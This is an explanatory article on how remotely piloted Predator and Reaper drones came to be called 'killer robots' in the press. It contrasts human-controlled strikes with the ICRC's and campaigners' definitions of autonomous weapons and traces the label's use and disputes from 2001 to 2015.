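# Why the press calls remotely piloted Predator and Reaper drones "killer robots"

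## How a Reaper is flown, and what would make a weapon autonomous

The MQ-1 Predator and the MQ-9 Reaper are armed American aircraft with nobody on board. Crews on the ground fly them, watch through their cameras and fire their missiles, often from another continent. Since the 2000s some journalists and columnists have called them "killer robots". Campaigners who want a treaty on killer robots use the phrase differently, for weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Air forces dislike even the word "drone", which covers any aircraft without a person on board, and prefer "remotely piloted aircraft". Whether the press label fits depends first on who or what decides that a Reaper fires.

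The US Air Force sent the Predator out unarmed, for surveillance, in July 1995 and flew the aircraft's first armed mission in October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, according to James Thompson's *Sunsetting the MQ-1 Predator*, an Air Force history. The Predator carried two Hellfires, laser-guided missiles of about 100 pounds each. The larger Reaper followed in 2007 and can carry up to eight Hellfires, or a mixture of missiles and guided bombs. The Air Force retired its last Predators in March 2018, according to Pima Air & Space Museum's *General Atomics MQ-1B Predator*. Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) flew Reapers from 2007 until October 2025, when, by its own account, it replaced them with the Protector (MQ-9B), a newer member of the same family.

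The United States still flies Reapers, but in shrinking numbers. By August 2026 it had lost at least 45 of them in its war with Iran, roughly a quarter of the fleet, according to officials quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military has lost roughly 25% of its Reaper drones* (2026). The manufacturer, General Atomics, has closed the production line for the original model and would need two to three years to restart it, according to *Heavy losses of MQ-9 Reaper to factor in future plans to divest* (Stassis, 2026). The Inquirer article says the Pentagon is phasing out the Reaper, but Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said in May that "we are not divesting the MQ-9" (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Air Force Chief*).

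### One strike, step by step

Two crews share each flight. The first works at an airfield in or near the war zone and handles take-off and landing over a direct radio link, which needs a clear line between antenna and aircraft. After take-off, it hands the Reaper to a second crew, which controls it by satellite. The Air Force has worked this way since 2003 and calls it remote split operations. Control can change hands again during a mission. In *How are Drones Changing Warfare?* (2020), air power specialist Sophy Antrobus describes how a pilot in Nevada could pass a Reaper over Iraq to a colleague in Lincolnshire. At this stage people decide where the aircraft goes, and computers carry their commands to it and keep it stable.

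The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* fact sheet lists a basic crew of two. The pilot controls the aircraft and commands the mission, and a sensor operator beside the pilot runs the cameras and guides the weapons. The RAF adds a mission intelligence coordinator, who gives the other two checks and updates. Crews change every eight hours, and many more people take part in the work. Drone Wars UK's *Watching, Killing* (2017) reports that Peter Lee, an academic who studied the RAF's Reaper crews, reviewed the unedited video of a strike on a sniper with the pilot who had flown it and found that officers at the command centre had also taken part.

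The aircraft's computers can blend daylight and infrared video into one picture, but people identify who is in it. A researcher writing in The Conversation describes an RAF crew operating a drone over Afghanistan. More than one intelligence source had named the crew's target as a Taliban fighter, and long observation had then confirmed his identity and what he was doing.

Authorisation usually comes from outside the crew. Thompson's *Cleared hot*, an Air Force account of a typical attack, describes a crew waiting for a joint terminal attack controller, a specialist on the ground who directs aircraft onto targets, to confirm the target and clear the attack. The crew then runs through its checklists and the pilot squeezes the trigger. Lee told Forces News that he sat beside an RAF pilot during a strike on two Islamic State fighters with a motorbike, and watched the pilot obtain a "Nine Line"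 authorisation, the standard strike briefing, and then legal approval. When the pilot called "rifle", the word for a missile launch, Lee estimated that the man on the screen had about thirty seconds to live.

During those thirty seconds, the missile steers itself toward a laser spot that the sensor operator holds on the target. A seeker in its nose detects the reflected light, and its guidance system adjusts the fins. The missile cannot tell a fighter from a civilian. It follows the laser wherever the operator points it, so if someone walks into view, the crew can still move the spot to open ground. Some of the Reaper's bombs instead use satellite navigation to reach coordinates that people have supplied.

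Just before release, the sensor operator thought he had glimpsed a second person at the edge of the picture. The pilot had seen nothing, and the crew had both clearance and permission to fire under their rules of engagement, but they talked it over and called off the attack on the Taliban fighter. Accounts like this one come from air forces or from researchers whom air forces have let in, and they cover military strikes, not those of the CIA, which has run its own campaigns in Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen. They are therefore poor evidence that crews are generally careful, though they are good evidence that a crew of two could stop an attack that everyone above them had approved.

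### What the aircraft does by itself

Much of a Reaper's flying needs no manual control, since an autopilot can hold its height and course. Crews long landed the aircraft manually, but General Atomics has since developed automatic take-off and landing for the MQ-9 family. The Reaper behaves most like a robot when its satellite link fails. *361st Expeditionary Attack Squadron MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* (Bentley, 2022) explains that the aircraft then flies itself to an area the crew programmed in advance and stays there until someone regains control.

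This fallback does not always save the aircraft. One of the officials behind the Inquirer's report said that an unspecified number of the Reapers lost in the Iran war had crashed after their links failed. In September 2009 a crew lost control of a Reaper on a combat mission over Afghanistan, and it flew on toward Tajikistan until an American fighter pilot hit its engine with a missile. That is about as close as a Reaper has come to the runaway machine of the films, but only its course had escaped human control, and nobody has reported that it attacked anything.

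Targeting on the MQ-9 has become slightly more automated. An upgrade in the 2010s added software that automatically detects possible threats and can track twelve moving objects at once. This software affects what a crew notices, and so can indirectly affect whom it attacks, but it does not fire weapons. The Air Force's fact sheet, current as of January 2025, lists no function that chooses a target or releases a weapon, and Air Force Test Center's *MQ-9 Reaper Successfully Destroyed a Remotely Controlled Target Using Hellfire Missile* includes "weapons employment" among the ground crew's controls. Outsiders cannot fully verify this, because software that recognises targets looks much the same from the ground whether or not a person must approve the shot.

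The Reaper's successor may be more autonomous. The Air Force has sped up work on a cheaper replacement, the Massed Modular Aircraft, whose airframe is meant to cost about $10 million (Novelly, *USAF speed up Reaper replacement after heavy losses in Iran*, 2026). Maj. Gen. Christopher Niemi told senators in May 2026 that the search for a successor would follow the model of an earlier programme for uncrewed combat aircraft, which had made autonomous operation a design requirement from the start (Air Force Times, *Air Force MQ-9 fleet drops to 135 aircraft after Iran combat losses*, 2026). "Autonomous operation" can mean only that an aircraft flies itself, so the requirement doesn't settle who would choose the targets.

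### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, makes the same distinction. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025, defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention after a person has activated it. Sensors detect characteristics such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signal. If the reading matches a stored "target profile", a general description of a type of target, the weapon strikes. The person who activated it therefore cannot know in advance who or what it will hit, or exactly when or where.

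A weapon can meet this definition without artificial intelligence or even a computer, as a landmine does. An aircraft does not meet it just by flying itself or by "locking on" to a target that someone has already chosen. The ICRC also excludes software that only proposes targets to people.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 250 organisations, defines autonomous weapons in nearly the same way. Its *Frequently asked questions* defines them as weapons for which sensor processing, not a person, determines what or whom to attack, and where and when. The campaign now reserves "killer robots" for the autonomous weapons it wants prohibited: those that target people, and those that nobody can use with meaningful human control. It links such control to understanding both the weapon and the context in which people might use it, and says nobody can really control a weapon that changes its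 own behaviour independently. For other autonomous weapons it wants rules, such as limits on how long and over how wide an area they may operate. It places weapons that recognise targets automatically but wait for an operator's approval in a separate group, "approval based systems". The campaign is also worried about these, partly because outsiders find it hard to verify how much such a system does on its own.

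The two organisations disagree about whether autonomous weapons are already in use. The ICRC counts mines, ship-defence guns and certain loitering munitions (small aircraft that circle over an area and then crash into a target) as autonomous weapons, and regards their use in war as established fact. The campaign says on an undated page that there are no verified reports yet of weapons whose sensor processing picks the target, place and time without human approval. It presumably means newer and more mobile weapons, but its definition would also cover the older ones.

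Much of the public debate uses different terms, based on a human's place in the "loop". With a human *in* the loop, as with a Reaper, the weapon attacks only when a person orders that attack. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon can attack by itself while a person watches and can override it. With a human *out of* the loop, nobody takes part after activation. In 2012, the advocacy group Human Rights Watch applied the word "robot" to all three categories.

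The categories are useful but can mislead. A supervised weapon of this kind is autonomous by the ICRC's definition, though officials can offer the term "on the loop" as reassurance because it sounds like human control. Almost all the autonomous weapons that armed forces now use have a supervisor who can intervene. A person can also be "in the loop" without understanding much about what they approve. The terms describe a setting more than a machine, since one gun may have both a manual and an automatic mode.

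### One test, three weapons

Under both definitions, the test is whether a person or sensor processing fixed the particular target, time and place of a given attack. The word "particular" matters because a person always chooses something. Someone who lays a mine, for example, chooses the road, but the mine's fuse determines which vehicle it hits and when.

In the strikes described above, people picked out one individual, watched him, obtained permission to attack him and chose when to release the missile. The missile's laser seeker is a sensor, but it steers toward a spot that the sensor operator has set, which is the "locking on" that the ICRC excludes. A Reaper that loses its link and circles by itself is navigating, not attacking. Because a person determines each attack, the Reaper is not an autonomous weapon and so cannot be a killer robot in the campaign's sense.

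Unlike the Reaper, the Phalanx is an autonomous weapon when it runs in automatic mode. It is a rapid-firing gun with its own radar, which many warships carry as a last defence against incoming missiles. A missile skimming the waves may leave the crew only seconds to respond, so in automatic mode the gun's radar searches the sky, its computer checks whether an object's speed and course fit those of a threat, and the gun aims and fires. A sailor switches it on and can stop it, but does not choose the particular missile, the instant of firing, or where the shells meet the missile. The ICRC counts the whole class of close-in weapon systems as autonomous weapons. Few people would call the Phalanx a killer robot, and they would have little reason to under the campaign's definition, because the gun shoots at missiles, close to the ship, under supervision.

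A radar-seeking loitering munition, of which Israel's Harpy is the best-known example, is a harder case. Its crew launches it toward an area where they expect enemy air defences, and it can circle there for hours while its receiver scans for radar signals. When a signal matches the stored profile, the munition dives on the source. People choose the search area and the type of target, but sensor processing determines which radar it strikes, when and where. It is therefore also an autonomous weapon, and its strikes are much harder to predict than those of a gun mounted on a ship's deck. A truck-mounted radar that stood in an empty field at launch may be parked beside a clinic two hours later. On the ICRC's reading of the law, the commander must judge beforehand whether every strike the munition might make would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it stays active.

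Whether the radar-hunting munition is also a killer robot depends on whether the limits its users set in advance amount to meaningful control, and people who accept the same definition can disagree about that. It targets equipment, not people, although radars have crews. Other loitering munitions send video back to an operator who picks the target, so the test groups them with the Reaper. The test depends on how a weapon works in a given attack, not on what it looks like. If engineers connected a Reaper's detection software to its missiles and removed the need for a pilot to pull the trigger, it would become an autonomous weapon but look the same from the ground.

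## 2001 to 2012: how the label became attached to Predators and Reapers

Reporters who called the Reaper a robot generally knew that it had a crew. In July 2007, before the aircraft's first combat deployment, the Associated Press sent newspapers a story about plans to base it in Iraq. The story, *Air-attack robots Iraq-bound* (Hanley, 2007), announced "aviation history's first robot attack squadron", but also described the satellite link and the two-person crew, with the pilot at a video console in Nevada. The Lawrence Journal-World in Kansas ran it under a different headline, *U.S. readies robot air attack squadron*. In straight news of this kind, "robot" meant an aircraft with nobody on board, and reporters were not yet adding the word "killer".

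That October, the British technology site The Register jokingly called the Reaper a "killbot". Its article, *Reaper aerial killbot harvests its first fleshies*, covered the aircraft's first strike, on insurgents in the Afghan province of Oruzgan, as if machines had begun a war on humanity. The site called the Air Force's staff the aircraft's "human quislings" and hoped that an electromagnetic pulse bomb would arrive in time. The facts came from an ordinary Air Force Times report.

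In February 2008 a similar phrase appeared in the title of a serious text, the University of Sheffield's *Killer military robots pose latest threat to humanity* (2008), a press release about a lecture by the roboticist Noel Sharkey. It warned of future weapons that would decide whom to kill, and stated that for now a human was always in the loop. Discover's *Killer Military Robots Gaining Independence* was also about future machines, but one of its present-day examples was the American drone armed with Hellfires. It added that people in Nevada controlled the firing.

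Commentators later applied the phrase to the aircraft themselves. A Foreign Policy In Focus column of May 2010, which the website Common Dreams carried as *Of Drone Wars and Buffalo Urine*, twice called the CIA's drones in Pakistan "killer robots". Yet its legal case against the CIA depended on the people who flew them. These were civilian agents and contractors, and the column quoted a law professor, Gary Solis, who considered them unlawful combatants. In a speech that the Dutch think tank Clingendael put online, Homan (2011) also called armed drones "killer robots", and a few sentences later mentioned their pilots in the Nevada desert. By August 2012 the phrase needed no explanation. MERIP's *Fighting Over Drones* (2012), an article in a magazine on Middle Eastern politics, reported that some American counterinsurgency experts felt "discomfort with the killer robots".

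### Johann Hari's column

Most of these writers used the label loosely, but Johann Hari built an argument on it in a January 2010 column for the British newspaper The Independent. Common Dreams reprinted the column online as *The Age of the Killer Robot is No Longer a Sci-Fi Fantasy*. Hari begins by announcing that the "autonomous killer robot" has arrived and is in use. He says he means machines that go out into the world and decide for themselves to kill, which is close to what campaigners now mean by the phrase.

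The evidence Hari gives next is about machines other than Predators and Reapers. He writes that the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 with no robots, had 2,400 by the end of 2005 and had 12,000 when he was writing. The same figures appear in *Military Robots and the Laws of War* (2009), an essay by Singer, a defence analyst whose book Hari recommends. In the essay, the figures cover only robots on the ground in Iraq. Singer's leading examples are the PackBot and the Talon, which soldiers drive up to roadside bombs to inspect them or take them apart.

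Hari counts drone attacks as robot attacks. He tells readers that whenever they hear of one in Afghanistan or Pakistan, an unmanned robot is dropping bombs on people: "Push a button and it flies away, kills, and comes home." This description leaves out the crew. His other example is SWORDS, a small tracked vehicle with a machine gun, which he says can fire at any target it "chooses" (his quotation marks). According to Singer, SWORDS had very little intelligence of its own, and a soldier watched through its five cameras and steered and fired it by radio or cable.

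Hari then concedes that "most are controlled by a soldier" at the moment, often from 7,500 miles away. "Most" suggests that some are not, but Hari names none. He argues instead that enemies can jam the signal, so the military is building robots that "start to make their own decisions" when they lose contact. When a Reaper loses its link, its software determines only where it flies, but Hari makes this sound like a decision about whom to kill.

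The rest of Hari's column mixes two sets of objections. The first set assumes that the machine picks the target. Hari objects that software goes wrong, that robots can hardly tell an apple from a tomato, and that nobody can punish a machine for a war crime. These are serious objections to an autonomous weapon, but in a Predator strike a person tells the fighter from the civilian, and a court could try that person. The second set assumes that a human is doing the killing. Hari argues that leaders will go to war more readily if their own soldiers are safe and that people kill more easily at a distance, and he quotes a young lieutenant who found fighting by remote control like a video game. The lieutenant's remark is evidence against remote warfare only because he was making decisions. By mixing the two sets, Hari blames Predators for choosing their targets and gives the impression that autonomous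 weapons are already bombing Pakistan.

Hari approvingly cites the roboticist Illah Nourbakhsh, who wanted to outlaw autonomous military robots. That ban would not have applied to the drone strikes in Hari's column, because people piloted the drones remotely.

The NZ Herald also ran a shortened version of the column, titled *The rules of warfare are changing*. It keeps the opening claim and the concession, but it credits The Independent at the end and does not name Hari in the text, so readers could easily have mistaken it for a news report.

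### The Reaper's name and the Terminator films

The Air Force itself used the word "killer" to describe the Reaper. In September 2006 its chief of staff, General T. Michael Moseley, announced the name "Reaper", which airmen had suggested, and said it "captures the lethal nature of this new weapon system". The U.S. Air Force's *'Reaper' moniker given to MQ-9 unmanned aerial vehicle* presented the aircraft as the service's first "hunter-killer" drone, unlike earlier ones, which had mainly done surveillance. Another Air Force article, *Reaper friend to allies grim reaper to foes*, quoted a squadron commander in Iraq who said the aircraft "was built around being both a hunter and a killer".

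In *The Terminator* (1984), "hunter-killers" are flying machines that exterminate people for a computer. The Air Force's announcement does not mention the film, but The Register quoted the official designation and in the next paragraph compared the Reaper with the film's machines. The name's influence is documented in that article, at least. Hari quotes Arnold Schwarzenegger's lines but not the Air Force's term, so there is evidence that the films influenced him, but it is at most a guess that the aircraft's name did.

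Editors also added film references to articles. The political scientist Charli Carpenter, in Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014), points out that editors usually choose the headlines and pictures for opinion pieces, and says authors had often told her the Hollywood imagery dismayed them. By her account, the press was using *Terminator* and *Battlestar Galactica* in stories about autonomous weapons by 2007 at the latest, six years before the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began, so the campaign cannot have started the habit.

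The magazine feature *How Does a Terminator Know When to Not Terminate?* (Anderson, 2010) oddly pairs a headline about a machine's decision with an opening scene in which people have to decide. A Reaper pilot at an Air Force base in Nevada has spotted four men on an Afghan hilltop, and nobody yet knows whether they are Taliban.

### "Drone", "unmanned" and "robot"

*Outsourcing War to Machines*, a book on military robotics, partly blames the word "drone" for the label. The book reserves the term for aircraft that fly a programmed route with nobody in control, such as targets for gunnery practice. It argues that calling a Predator a drone "grammatically absolves the operator", as if strikes simply happened. But by the usual account, the US Navy adopted the word in the 1930s for radio-controlled target planes, in reference to a British one called the Queen Bee, so the first drones had operators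 too.

"Unmanned" may mislead in the same way. The journalist Tara McKelvey objected that a Predator or Reaper is really "a team of human beings" (McKelvey (2013), in *Media Coverage of the Drone Program*). Officials had let reporters interview drone operators during the Bush administration, but after a 2009 Washington Post article about the encryption of drone video, the Air Force closed its main drone base to reporters for more than three years. The closure may have made the crews easier to forget, but it came too late to explain the jokes and headlines of 2007 and 2008. Nobody in these sources tested whether either word changes who readers think is in charge. Both explanations are plausible inferences.

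A 2011 exchange is better evidence that people understood "robot" broadly. In June, Carpenter and her student Lina Shaikhouni published an article in *Foreign Policy* that listed "Drones are 'killer robots'" first among four misconceptions. They argued that drones have many uses besides killing, and that an aircraft controlled by a person is not a robot. Brian Terrell, a peace activist whom police had arrested at the Nevada base in 2009, answered in CounterPunch's *War of the Killer Robots* (2011). He quoted a dictionary that defines a robot as a machine that works "automatically or by remote control", and pointed out that Singer and other specialists also called Predators robots. He defended the word "killer" by noting that Charles Manson, too, had spent most of his life doing things other than killing.

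Terrell was right about both words. Remote-controlled machines are robots in ordinary English, and "killer" is hard to dispute for an aircraft that its owner calls a hunter-killer. But Hari's readers learned that "killer robot" meant a machine that decides to kill, and the phrase can still suggest that even though the dictionary definition of "robot" includes remote-controlled machines.

Specialists had no settled vocabulary either. In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Sparrow (2007) asked who could be responsible if an artificially intelligent weapon committed a war crime. His argument concerns machines that would make their own choices in a strong sense, but his list of "autonomous weapon systems" already in service includes armed drones in general, and he discusses the "'Predator' robot drones" of the Afghan war. He adds that most existing systems still need some human supervision, and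 that weapons that only steer themselves raise no new ethical questions. A hurried reader could have noticed the list and missed these qualifications.

A member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists and philosophers that Sharkey had helped to found, defended the label differently in a comment on a blog post by Carpenter. He called it "overly pedantic" to quarrel over the label, since the public already saw drones as robot weapons. He also argued that drones were becoming more autonomous, since computers did much of the flying, software would increasingly help to identify targets, and the military wanted one person to run several drones. This is a stronger defence than the dictionary definition, because it does not depend on what a Predator could do in 2011. But it is a better reason to worry about drones and autonomous weapons together than to call them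 by the same name.

### Singer and Sharkey

Singer, then at the Brookings Institution, did more than most to join drones and ground robots in one story. The Center for the Study of the Drone's *The Drone Revolution Revisited* (2016) names his book *Wired for War* (2009), along with the Obama administration's wider use of drones, as a significant reason drones came to public attention. In a February 2009 essay, Singer places bomb-disposal machines, armed vehicles and Predators in a single "robotics revolution". He explains which machines people steer, but some of his phrasing is easy to misread. He writes that armed Predators took out about 115 targets in Afghanistan "on their own" in their first year, meaning without other aircraft to drop the bombs.

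Singer's influence on Hari is documented, since Hari cites him by name. Singer also influenced activists. The War Resisters League's *Robot Wars* credits him for its figures of 7,000 drones and 12,000 ground robots, then turns directly to the Predator's bombing missions.

Sharkey was a professor of artificial intelligence at Sheffield and, as most reporters mentioned, a judge on the television series *Robot Wars*. In Times Higher Education's *Danger, danger* (2009), he said that he had become aware of the threat in early 2007 and then spent six months reading US Air Force plans. He sought publicity because the military was using unmanned vehicles to kill, but he was frightened by "the next thing", armed robots that would choose their own targets. He said that he feared only people who gave "dumb" machines the capacity to kill, not Terminators.

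At his most careful, Sharkey distinguished the drones already in use from future autonomous robots. His 2008 newsletter article *The grim reality of robots at war* describes a 2002 Predator strike on a car of al-Qaeda suspects. The aircraft had navigated by itself, he writes, but pilots 7,000 miles away decided to fire, and such a strike carries "only the same ethical responsibilities as a traditional air strike". He then turns to autonomous robots, which he considered unlike any earlier weapon.

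Sharkey's June 2009 article for The Daily Telegraph, "March of the killer robots", was less careful, to judge from the extracts in Moral Machines' *Sharkey on Killer Robots in the Daily Telegraph* (2009). He moves from the budget for new Reapers to reports from Pakistan that Predator strikes had killed more than 600 civilians, and concludes that the operators were doing a poor job of "restraining their robotic servants". He adds that the human role is becoming "vanishingly small", and supports this by quoting Singer, who says that controllers have only a veto and half a second in which to use it. That might be true of a ship's automatic gun, but a Predator's crew fires the missile itself.

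Reporters combined the subjects in the same way. TechRadar's *Robotics Prof issues warning on military bots* reported Sharkey's estimate that a killer robot able to tell friend from foe was at least 50 years away, and soon after gave figures for drone attacks between 2006 and 2009. It is therefore documented that Sharkey used drones to introduce his warnings and that the coverage repeated this. It is a reasonable inference, but only an inference, that this led columnists such as Hari to confuse drones with the robots he was warning about.

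### How common the label was

Nobody appears to have counted how often the press called Predators and Reapers "killer robots". Carpenter and Shaikhouni came closest. They searched an index of opinion articles and readers' letters for "drone warfare", found 29 that dealt specifically with drones, and marked each passage that contained one of the misconceptions they were studying. In describing the method, Carpenter did not give the share that called drones killer robots, and 29 opinion pieces and letters would reveal little about news reporting. McKelvey counted far more articles on drone strikes in five leading American publications, 326 in 2009 and 625 in roughly the first eleven months of 2012, but did not record what they called the aircraft. The surviving examples show that the label was used in several kinds of writing, from satire to think-tank speeches, but not how common it was.

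## 2012 to 2015: campaigners and armed forces separate drones from autonomous weapons

The term "killer robots" began to acquire a fixed meaning in November 2012, when Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. *Losing Humanity* called for a treaty to ban weapons that could select and attack targets without human intervention. It said that nobody had built such weapons yet, but that some military and robotics experts expected them within 20 to 30 years.

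*Losing Humanity*, a 2012 Human Rights Watch report, used "robot" and "robotic weapon" for every unmanned weapon, from remote-controlled drones to machines with complete autonomy. It used "fully autonomous weapon", or "killer robot", only for machines with no human in the loop or with a human supervisor who has almost no influence. By these definitions, a remotely piloted Reaper is not a killer robot, even though it is a robotic weapon that kills people.

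A hurried reader of *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots* could easily miss the distinction between drones and autonomous weapons. The first chapter opens with Predators and Reapers, as an early sign that soldiers were moving away from their targets. The report calls them "robotic aerial vehicles" that "identify targets before a human decides to pull the trigger", although the crew does most of the identifying. It then quotes Singer, who compares the Predator to the Model T Ford, the first generation of something much bigger. The chapter's first paragraph does mention the person who fires, but in the middle of a passage about robots and a coming technological revolution. Elsewhere the report warns that robots lack compassion. It clearly means fully autonomous weapons, but under its own definition of "robot" the warning would also cover the Reaper, whose crew can feel compassion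 and call off an attack.

*Losing Humanity* had a reason to start with drones. It quotes a US Defense Department plan for "gradually reducing the degree of human control" over unmanned systems, and an Air Force forecast that people would increasingly monitor decisions instead of making them. These are fair evidence of what the armed forces intended, but the Predator was still remotely piloted.

*Losing Humanity* also helps to trace a mistake in Sharkey's 2009 newspaper article on Predators, which quoted Singer as saying that controllers have only a veto and half a second to use it. Human Rights Watch quotes what appears to be the same remark, but there Singer is describing C-RAM, a land-based version of the Phalanx gun that shoots down rockets and mortar shells.

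### The campaign leaves armed drones out

Seven organisations founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in New York in October 2012 and launched it in London on 23 April 2013. The campaign's launch statement, *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), mentions drones only as background, saying that they had changed warfare over the past decade and that several countries were now moving towards full autonomy. In it, Sharkey explains that killer robots are computer-directed weapons that find and attack targets after launch, not "self-willed 'Terminator'-style robots". Human Rights Watch (2013), which coordinated the campaign, demanded that a human should always be "in-the-loop", as was already the case with the Reaper.

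The day before the launch, about 65 people from 30 groups met at Amnesty International's offices in London. Some came from CODEPINK, Reprieve and Drone Wars UK, which were all campaigning against drone strikes, so the new campaign's scope was a delicate subject. The coordinator, Mary Wareham, reported that the campaign would not call for a ban on armed drones and would be careful in what it said about them (Wareham (2013), in *Report of the NGO Conference on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*). She called this an "evolving aspect" of the campaign and asked members to write in if its wording made them uncomfortable.

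Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch came closest at the meeting to giving a single reason for leaving drones out. He said drones involved extrajudicial killings and other objectionable things "even though there is a person in the loop". The campaign's main moral argument, that machines should not make life-and-death decisions, therefore did not apply to them. Goose also wanted to copy the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which governments had agreed before anyone used the weapons. Armed drones had been in use since 2001, so it was too late to do the same for them. This may have influenced the decision to leave them out, but that is an inference.

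Some participants worried that the campaign would seem to approve of whatever it left out. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who had helped found Sharkey's committee, said that arguments about human responsibility could make weapons with a human in the loop sound "good". He insisted that the campaign was not calling drones ethical and that people could still oppose them on other grounds. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British disarmament group, shared this worry about drawing lines and added that a person who simply presses a button when a red light goes on contributes very little.

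They had reason to worry, because that October Human Rights Watch confirmed in a question-and-answer document that the ban would not cover semi-autonomous weapons, which "raise different kinds of concerns". It also suggested that remotely controlled weapons could offer many of the benefits of autonomous ones, with human judgment and compassion added. This comes close to recommending drones over autonomous weapons.

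A contributor to the Oxford Politics Blog thought governments might exploit the distinction between drones and autonomous weapons. The contributor argued that hardly anyone wanted autonomous aircraft, so a government could support a ban on them without giving anything up, take credit for its good intentions and still buy armed drones. Germany was then considering such a purchase. The post named no government that had done this, so it was a prediction, though a reasonable one. Other groups avoided the problem by opposing both kinds of weapon. Drone Wars UK's *Our work* lists the group's campaigning on armed drones alongside its role as a "founder member" of the killer robots campaign.

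The campaign's name caused less argument. Most people in the communications workshop liked it because it was confrontational and got attention, and Wareham noted that science fiction had already given everyone an idea of what a killer robot looked like. But columnists had been calling Predators killer robots since at least 2010, so the campaign was trying to give a precise meaning to a phrase the press already used loosely.

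Only some coverage of the launch separated drones from autonomous weapons. Despite Sharkey's explanation, AFP's *Rights group launches campaign to ban 'killer robots'* (2013) began with "Terminator-style" machines and linked them to the rise of drone warfare. IBTimes UK's *Rage Against The Machines* described weapons with a human in the loop as "automated weapons" that armies already used. HuffPost UK's *Campaign To Stop Killer Robots Calls For Pre-Emptive Ban On Autonomous Killers* correctly reported that every drone then in use needed a person to select the target and fire.

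The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) made the same distinction in September 2013. Its questions and answers, which survive in French as *Armes autonomes* (2013), state that a drone is not a type of autonomous weapon because human operators have to select its targets and activate, direct and fire its weapons. The ICRC gave "killer robots" as another name for autonomous weapons, but did not join the calls for a ban.

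In 2013 the ICRC wrote that nobody had yet used autonomous weapons on a battlefield, and it put automated missile defences in a separate group. But it soon acknowledged, in a later English version titled *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, that some of these defences already identified and attacked targets autonomously. It barely changed its answer about drones, adding only that they may have an autopilot.

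### The visit to RAF Waddington

Britain's Ministry of Defence was more concerned about the word "drone". The RAF had been flying Reapers over Afghanistan from Waddington, in Lincolnshire, since April 2013, and on 18 December the ministry let journalists into the base for the first time. It wanted to "dispel some common myths", according to its *Unmanned aerial systems on show*.

One of the visitors came from The Independent, which had published Hari's column almost four years earlier. Its report, *Don't call them drones*, describes a metal cabin slightly smaller than a shipping container, where the pilot and the systems operator sit side by side in front of six screens. Flight Lieutenant Neil Pappini, a former Tornado jet pilot, said that a commander on the ground always made the decision to fire, in consultation with the crew. Phil Osborn, a senior RAF officer, stressed that the aircraft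 had a pilot and disliked the word "drone" because it suggested "something that is out of control", but a few paragraphs later the reporter called the aircraft "pilot-less planes".

The journalists could see that people flew the Reaper but learn little about what it did. A ministry official warned that he would cut off anyone who asked about foreign countries or the interpretation of the law. Nobody would say how many insurgents British drones had killed.

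The defence secretary, Philip Hammond, argued against the word "drone" in The Guardian that week, calling it the "most basic falsehood" in the debate because it made people think of computer-controlled machines without human oversight (Hammond (2013), in *Wild misrepresentations of the reality of drones*). He was right that the Reaper had human oversight but overstated his case against the word, since the drones of the 1930s also had human controllers. In The Hindu's reprint of the article, *In defence of drones*, he writes that British Reapers had flown more than 54,000 hours over Afghanistan and fired 459 weapons, and that the ministry knew of one strike that had killed civilians, with four deaths.

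Drone Wars UK, which monitors British drone operations, replied that the argument over names had again taken up "an extraordinary amount of time", while far more serious questions about remote warfare got less attention (Drone Wars UK's *MoD undertakes PR offensive on drones*). It also accused Hammond of answering a charge that serious critics had not made, that drones kill indiscriminately. A reader's letter to The Guardian, archived in News Sniffer's *Drones and the indefensible*, raised an objection that applies whatever the aircraft are called. The writer considered the casualty figure of four meaningless because the government had repeatedly said that it kept no count of civilian casualties in Afghanistan.

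Members of the House of Commons Defence Committee also visited the Waddington squadron and published their findings in March 2014. A pilot told them the public needed to know that the aircraft were "not robots, they're not autonomous", according to an extract in Geographical Imaginations' *UK Remote Control*. The committee used the ministry's term, "remotely piloted air systems", in the title of its report. It also urged the ministry to continue its "public awareness programme", which Drone Wars UK's *Defence Select Committee issues report on drones* (2014) described as public relations taking precedence over transparency.

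In *The drone evasion* (2014), Paul Rogers, who writes on international security, saw the committee's choice of words as part of a wider evasion. According to the ministry, Reapers had fired 418 weapons by the end of August 2013 and had killed civilians in only one known incident. Rogers asked how the ministry decided who was an insurgent, for example when a missile hit a family's compound, and found no sign that the committee had tried to find out. The official term was accurate, but using it did not settle that question.

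The committee published the government's policy on autonomy, which was that British weapons would always be under human control. UNA-UK, a member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, welcomed this and asked the government to define "human control".

The official vocabulary did not catch on. A week after the committee's report, the website Informed Comment covered it under a headline about "the unreliability of killer robots" (Ross and Serle (2014), in *Drones Gone Wild*). In September 2015 the peer who opened a House of Lords debate on civilian aircraft chose "drones" over the official abbreviation, "RPAS", because it was less clunky and easier for the public to follow (Parallel Parliament (2015)).

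The following month Prime Minister David Cameron announced that the RAF would replace its Reapers with an aircraft called Protector, under a programme previously named Scavenger. The new name emphasises the people the aircraft is supposed to defend, whereas the US Air Force had chosen "Reaper" to capture its weapon's "lethal nature". The renaming may have been another public relations effort. Like the Reaper, the Protector is an armed aircraft with a crew on the ground, and neither name indicates who decides to fire.

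### The RAF's own journal argues for "drone"

Two writers in the RAF's journal, *Air Power Review*, thought the military was fighting a losing battle. Killeen and Jordan, in *RPAS*, agree that the word "drone" causes confusion. They start from a definition of a drone as "a remote controlled pilotless aircraft", which fits the Reaper. But people may hear only "pilotless" and assume that no human is involved, which can easily lead to "killer robots". The official term avoids this by including the pilot. It also covers the whole system, which includes the aircraft, ground station, radio links and crew.

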